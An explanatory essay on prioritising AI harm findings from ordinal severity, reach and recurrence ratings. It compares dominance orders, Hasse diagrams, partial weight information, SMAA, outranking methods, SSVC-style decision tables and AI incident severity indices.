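A team could estimate a finding's effects instead of measuring how bad people think it is. In *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (2023), Jenkins and Nericcio found that ratings such as "low, medium, or high" were still the state of the art in assessing AI risk. An expert told them that nobody could say what damage a given kind of AI output was likely to cause. Jenkins and Nericcio thought numerical estimates were most realistic in narrow cases where people agree about what matters, such as a system that diagnoses one type of skin cancer whose prognosis is well understood.

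*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. For a nuclear plant, engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage the core and estimate the probability of each. In the AI version, assessors trace paths from a system's capabilities to harms in society, choose a likelihood band and a severity band for each, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

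The bands cover orders of magnitude because there are too few past cases to support exact probabilities. Each band stands for a range of a real quantity, unlike the levels of a risk matrix it may resemble, so assessors can multiply the bands and keep track of the uncertainty.

Long chains of events make such ranges too wide to use. If a harm requires four steps and assessors know each step's probability only to within a factor of ten, the combined estimate spans a factor of 10,000. Comparisons can be more precise than totals, because shared steps cancel. If two findings both depend on the same kind of user following the same kind of advice, the team can compare them without knowing how often that happens.

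Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why the older method fits AI badly. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network that way. Retraining changes how a model behaves, so an estimate can soon be out of date. A capable model may also fail in ways its assessors never listed, and the estimate leaves those out.

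Researchers haven't settled on a standard approach. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models, and that established risk methods have seen limited use on the most advanced systems. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare two leading proposals. One estimates risk scenario by scenario, while the other sets thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they identify open questions that include how to structure the models, what evidence to put into them and how to validate them. They argue that progress will also depend on independent evaluation and on institutions that keep the models up to date.

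A rough estimate can still help the team. The wrong tax deadline (B) cost users about $200,000 in total. Suppose encouragement of self-harm (A) reached 50 at-risk users, and each such reply has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a death. If the team values preventing a death at $10 million, A's average loss is between $50,000 and $5 million. B's loss falls inside that range, so the team can't tell which is worse from this estimate, but A is worse if the chance of a death is above 1 in 2,500 per reply.

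The utilities put A clearly first because they carry over an omission from the team's form, which doesn't rate how likely the user is to act on the reply. Severity 5 describes what happens if the user does act, and recurrence counts how often the reply appears.

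## What can be decided without a single number?

Neither the loss estimate nor the team's ratings determine the order of A and B. The ratings do determine the order of other pairs, and a team can often decide what to do next from those pairs plus one or two extra judgements.

### Drawing the order that the ratings support

Dominance ranks B (the wrong tax deadline) above C (the wrong refund advice) and C above D (the insulting tone), but it does not rank A (encouragement of self-harm).

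A *Hasse diagram* shows a partial order as dots and lines. Each dot is a finding, and a line runs up from a finding to one that dominates it, unless a third finding lies between them. The team's diagram is a column with B at the top, C in the middle and D at the bottom. Finding A is off to one side with no lines.

A *linear extension* is a complete ranking that agrees with the partial order. The team's partial order has four, because A can go in any of four places around B, C and D. The table gives each finding's rank in each extension, with 1 as the worst.

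| Complete ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B, A, C, D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B, C, A, D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, D, A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average rank | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 |

The averages put B first, then A and C tied, then D, but averaging treats the four rankings as equally likely, and nothing in the ratings supports that. A averages 2.5 only because it can't be compared with any other finding, and averaging always puts such a finding in the middle.

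The averages also depend on what else is on the list. Suppose someone logs a fifth finding, a long-winded greeting rated 1 for severity, 2 for reach and 2 for recurrence. D dominates it, but A doesn't, because A reaches fewer people. A could now rank anywhere from first to fifth, with an average rank of 3, while C's average is 2.4. Adding the greeting therefore moves encouragement of self-harm (A) behind the refund advice (C).

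### A test on pesticides

Rainer Brüggemann and other environmental scientists use Hasse diagrams to rank chemicals. In *Order–Theoretical Tools to Support Risk Assessment of Chemicals* (2012), De Loof, Rademaker and colleagues applied the technique to 17 pesticides that Italian farmers used heavily. They compared the pesticides on four factors that affect how much of each reaches the groundwater: how long it lasts in soil, how well it dissolves, how little it evaporates, and how many tonnes farmers used.

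Dominance settles only 20 of the 136 pairs. (The paper gives 40 because it counts each pair in both directions.) That leaves more than 638 billion complete rankings, so the researchers used an algorithm that finds the average ranks without listing them all. Above about 30 items even that usually takes too long, and people approximate. One simple formula is

average rank ≈ (*G* + 1)(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1 − *U*),

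where *N* is the number of items, *G* is how many dominate the item in question, and *U* is how many can't be compared with it. For the team's four findings it happens to give the exact averages.

The pesticide with the worst average rank was TCA, a weedkiller. A monitoring study didn't confirm it as a problem, although the rest of the ranking matched the monitoring fairly well. De Loof and colleagues explain that TCA ranked worst because it dominates seven other pesticides, more than any other does. Three pesticides could not be compared with any of the others, and all three received the middle rank, 9. One of them, methyl bromide, had the second-highest usage.

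The researchers then gave persistence and usage priority over the other two properties. By their index, this raised the number of ranked pairs from 20 to 83, and four pesticides now ranked above TCA. Most of the new ranking came from one judgement about which properties matter more, which the chemical data alone couldn't have settled.

They also tried ignoring small differences between pesticides. That method rescales each property and adds up the results. This may be reasonable for quantities measured in tonnes or days, but with the team's ratings the results would again depend on the labels.

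### What a little knowledge of the weights adds

The team's raters could similarly agree that going from severity 2 to severity 5 adds at least as much harm as going from the lowest reach to the highest. They would give no numbers and assume only that harm on the three axes adds up in some way.

A and C have the same recurrence. A's severity is 5 and C's is 2. C has the higher reach, 3 against A's 1, but that gap is only part of the full range, so A is worse than C. A is worse than D for the same reason. A and B remain unranked because B also has a higher recurrence, which the judgement doesn't cover. This one judgement cuts the four possible rankings to two: A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D.

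Kirkwood and Sarin's *Ranking with Partial Information* (1985) shows when partial knowledge of the weights is enough to rank a pair, and applies the method to materials for containing nuclear waste. Suppose the team has the raters' earlier answers about levels, such as severity 2 being worth 5% of the full swing in severity, but the raters can't agree on exact weights. They agree only that the severity swing matters at least as much as the reach swing, and the reach swing at least as much as the recurrence swing.

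Infinitely many sets of weights fit that description, but the difference between two weighted sums is always smallest at one of three extreme cases.

| Weights for severity, reach, recurrence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

A leads in all three rows, so it leads under every set of weights the raters could accept. The last row is close, though. If severity 2 were worth more than 10% of the full swing, B would lead in that row, and A and B would again be unranked.

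A team that wants a single set of weights can average the three rows, which gives about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* calls these rank order centroid weights and finds that they pick the best option more accurately than two other formulas that use only the order of the weights. They assume that all the permitted weights are equally likely, much as average ranks assume that all the complete rankings are equally likely.

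### Drawing the weights at random

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA) draws thousands of sets of weights and counts how often each option takes each rank. If the team uses the same level percentages and treats all weights as equally likely, A comes first in 47% of draws, second in 29%, third in 1% and last in 23%.

As in the random-label test, these shares aren't probabilities that A is the worst harm. A comes last in 23% of draws, but only with weights that give severity less than a third as much influence as reach, and probably nobody on the team believes in those weights. If the team keeps only the draws that match the agreed order of the weights, A always comes first.

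A variant called SMAA-O handles ordinal ratings, according to *A new dominance intensity method to deal with ordinal information*. It has to draw values for the levels as well as the weights, so it combines SMAA with something close to the random-label test.

### Letting the axes vote

*Outranking* methods give each axis a number of votes. The best known are the ELECTRE family, which Bernard Roy began in France in the 1960s. Suppose severity has two votes, and reach and recurrence have one each. One finding outranks another if it is at least as bad on axes that together have three or more of the four votes.

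A is at least as severe as C and recurs as often, so it gets three votes and outranks C. It outranks D in the same way. Against B, A gets only the two votes for severity and B gets the other two, so neither outranks the other. A and B are therefore at the top, unranked against each other, followed by C and then D. Relabelling the levels can't change this order, because the rule only compares levels within one axis.

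The votes don't reflect how much worse a finding is, so one extra level of reach counts as much as four extra levels. ELECTRE methods therefore usually add a veto, such as a rule that no finding below severity 4 may outrank one at severity 5.

Voting can also go round in circles. Give each axis one vote, require two out of three, and take these findings:

| Finding | Severity | Reach | Recurrence |
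|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X outranks Y on severity and recurrence, Y outranks Z on severity and reach, and Z outranks X on reach and recurrence. The team can treat all three as tied or raise the number of votes needed, but the votes alone don't determine which comes first. De Loof and colleagues warn that the same problem can arise from merging partial orders by accepting any comparison that appears in at least one of them.

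### Tables that lead to an action

All of these methods try to rank findings against each other. A decision table skips the ranking and maps the levels directly to an action, as the car industry's Action Priority table does. The most developed example is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Spring and colleagues proposed as a replacement for CVSS scores. They called their decision trees an "informed hypothesis" and invited others to test them.

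CISA (2022) publishes its own version. An analyst answers four questions about a software flaw:

1. Are attackers exploiting it? (No; no, but a working method is public; yes)
2. Can attackers automate the attack? (No; yes)
3. How much control does it give them over the software? (Partial; total)
4. How much would an attack affect essential work and public well-being? (Low; medium; high)

The answers make 36 combinations, and each leads to one of four outcomes. *Track* means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and *Track\** adds closer monitoring. *Attend* means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner, and *Act* means involving the leadership and fixing it as soon as possible. These are the 12 combinations for flaws that attackers are already exploiting:

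| Automatable | Control | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

*SSVC.pm* (2026), a post about a programming tool for SSVC, applies the table to the Log4Shell flaw. Attackers exploit the flaw, can automate the attack and gain total control. The outcome is Attend for an organisation where the flaw affects nothing essential, and Act for one that depends on the affected software.

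The fourth answer comes from a smaller table that combines a rating for essential work with one for public well-being and always returns the worse of the two. This is the maximum rule written out in words, so it needs levels that match across the two axes. For example, losing an essential function and an attack likely to kill several people both count as "high". Some readers will object to giving these the same level, but the judgment is explicit.

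The full table obeys a rule in *Decision Points are Ordered Sets*, from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group that maintains SSVC. Under this rule, which is dominance again, a flaw that is at least as bad as another on every question never gets a milder outcome. When each of two flaws is worse on a different question, dominance doesn't rank them, so whoever wrote the table had to decide.

Those decisions can rank flaws in ways that a sum of scores can't. Suppose attackers can automate one flaw but gain only partial control from it, while a second flaw can't be automated but gives total control. If nobody is exploiting either and the impact is high, the first gets Attend and the second gets the less urgent Track\*. If a working method is public and the impact is medium, the first gets Track and the second gets the more urgent Track\*, so their order reverses. A sum could never reverse the order,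 because the answers about exploitation and impact would add the same amount to both flaws, and a product of positive numbers couldn't reverse it either, because they would multiply both by the same amount.

Whether CISA intended this reversal or overlooked it, a critic can name the rows involved. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* recommends working from numbered rows because the easiest way to raise a doubt is to say "I'm unsure about row 16". It asks organisations to keep the same questions and change only the outcomes, so that two teams with different risk appetites can see exactly where they differ.

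CERT/CC warns against big tables too. An early version had 225 rows for four outcomes, so analysts spent time on distinctions that didn't affect the result. Its rule of thumb is that a table with four outcomes may be too big once it passes 60 rows. The team's form has 125 combinations, so it would need to merge some levels. Here is one possibility, where "many" means a reach of 4 or 5 and "often" a recurrence of 3 or more:

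| Severity | Few, seldom | Few, often | Many, seldom | Many, often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fix now | Fix now | Fix now | Fix now |
| 3 or 4 | Next release | Next release | Next release | Fix now |
| 1 or 2 | Log | Log | Log | Next release |

The team would fix the encouragement of self-harm now, correct the tax deadline in the next release, and log the refund advice and the insulting tone. The top row reflects a strong value judgement that the most severe harms justify immediate work however few people they reach. Multiplying the team's scores had built in the opposite judgement without making it visible.

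A table can still be built on the wrong questions. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 attacks on language models with CVSS, SSVC and two other schemes, using AI models as raters and checking their reasoning. The ratings varied little from one attack to another. Questions written for software flaws may not separate a mild jailbreak from a dangerous one, whether or not a formula combines the answers into a score.

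The order of the sorting criteria also matters. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool for ranking risks in AI agents, treats CVSS scores as ordinal and sorts risks instead of doing arithmetic on the scores. It sorts first by whether someone has confirmed that a risk factor is present, then by the severity of the linked flaw. A confirmed factor with a low-severity flaw therefore ranks above an unevaluated factor with a critical flaw. Changing the scores while keeping their order doesn't affect this ranking, but a security team might well want the critical flaw ranked first.

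### Keeping the ratings apart

Another option is to publish a *severity profile*, a list with one rating for each kind of harm, and let readers combine the ratings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* does this for about 1,600 incidents. An AI model reads the reports and rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, including physical, psychological and epistemic harm, using five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic.

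A profile keeps information that a total loses, such as whether an incident was severe for one kind of harm or minor for six. Users who want a ranked list can sort incidents by their highest rating, but this uses the maximum again and assumes that a "severe" financial harm is as bad as a "severe" physical one.

The ratings themselves are unreliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on the ten kinds of harm then in use, and their weighted kappa was only 0.31. Several AI models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least that well, but 0.31 is weak agreement. Errors of this size matter for partial orders because one changed rating can remove a comparison. If a rater moved the insulting tone from 2 to 3 for recurrence, the refund advice would no longer dominate it.

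Profiles can also miss harms that are spread across categories. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tested it on ten. One criterion is that severity reaches at least Level 4 of 5 in any category. Judged against the scale's quantified descriptions, a wave of sexual deepfakes and a pattern of psychological harm to chatbot users each scored Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none.

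The flowchart did escalate both incidents, but only after it had grouped many small cases and assessed them together. Gomez and colleagues point out that it has no way to combine categories. A table could combine them without arithmetic. For instance, one row could treat Level 3 in three categories as equivalent to Level 4 in one, though someone would have to justify the choice of three.

Because the tracker rates one incident at a time, it also leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

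### Does AI Harmonics need only the order?

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index that turns ordinal severities into a single number for each category of harm, supposedly without assuming anything about the gaps between levels. The paper tests the index on 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each recording a category of harm and a group of people affected.

In this test, "severity" means who suffered the harm. The researchers put nine groups in order, from artists (least severe) through workers and users to the general public (most severe). For each category, they plot a curve that rises one equal step per group, with the horizontal distance showing that group's share of the harm. The index, AIH, is the area under the curve. Working out that area gives a much simpler formula:

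AIH = (average position − ½) / *M*,

where *M* is the number of groups and a group's position is its place in the order, from 1 to 9.

The claim is therefore true in one sense, because AIH doesn't change if someone labels the general public 10 instead of 9. The formula replaces the labels with their positions in the order and averages those, which treats every step between neighbouring groups as equal. Ferrante and colleagues did the same to search scores. This avoids the relabelling problem only by making everybody use the positions as labels.

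Adding a group that suffers no harm can change which category ranks first. Suppose all the harm in category X falls on the middle of three groups, while 55% of the harm in category Y falls on the lowest and 45% on the highest. X scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.47. If we add an unharmed group between the middle and the top, X falls to 0.38 and Y to 0.46, so Y ranks first even though the harm is the same. This could affect the real results, since investors and "subjects" (people targeted by a system they don't control) hardly appear in the data but each count as a full step on the scale.

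The order of the groups matters even more. Political and economic harms score highest, at 0.85, while physical harms, which include deaths, score 0.73. Political harms fall mostly on the government and the general public, the two groups at the top of the list. The index has no term for how badly anyone was hurt. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative, and found that a few random swaps between neighbouring groups barely changed the ranking. But when they tried the most and least favourable orders, the scores for both political and physical harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86.

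They also report that AIH agrees closely with an older measure, the Criticality Index. This agreement isn't evidence for either measure, because they also show that each is a linear function of the other.

The curves are more useful than the index. If two curves don't cross, the order of the two categories stays the same under any labels that keep the groups in order, as it did for benchmark averages. If they cross, the data alone don't determine the order, and AIH ranks the categories by assuming equal steps.

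### Someone has to go first

The practical objection to partial orders is that they leave too much undecided, and with many axes they leave nearly everything undecided. Dominance ranks 42% of the pairs of combinations on the team's three-axis form. With 13 axes of five levels, it would rank about 0.3% if the ratings were unrelated and all levels equally common. It ranks a larger share of real incident pairs because most of their ratings are Negligible, but it still can't rank two incidents that each cause only one kind of harm if those kinds differ.

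The number of candidates for first place also grows as axes are added. Among 100 findings with unrelated ratings and no ties, about 14 would have no other finding rated higher on every axis if there were three axes, and about 99 if there were 13. A diagram with 99 findings at the top would not help an engineer choose which to address first.

This is a good reason to keep the number of axes small and to ask for the extra judgements that rank more pairs. It is a weaker reason to go back to multiplying, which ranks the remaining pairs without anyone having compared them. A team also rarely needs a complete ranking to decide what to start on. Of the four findings, only A and B are candidates, since C and D each rank below another finding, and two engineers could take one each.

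With only one engineer, the team has to choose what to fix first, and it can consider things the ratings leave out, such as how long each fix would take. Correcting a tax deadline may take ten minutes, while changing how a model responds to a person in danger may take weeks. The engineer could correct the deadline and then start on A, without anyone deciding which was worse. If both jobs would take weeks, the team has one comparison to debate, and it can write down its answer and the reason.

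Large companies can't hold that discussion for every finding, and their software will list the findings in some order anyway. It can sort them by the action a decision table assigns to each, then by how long each has waited. Sorting by waiting time is fair, and people are unlikely to mistake it for a measure of harm.
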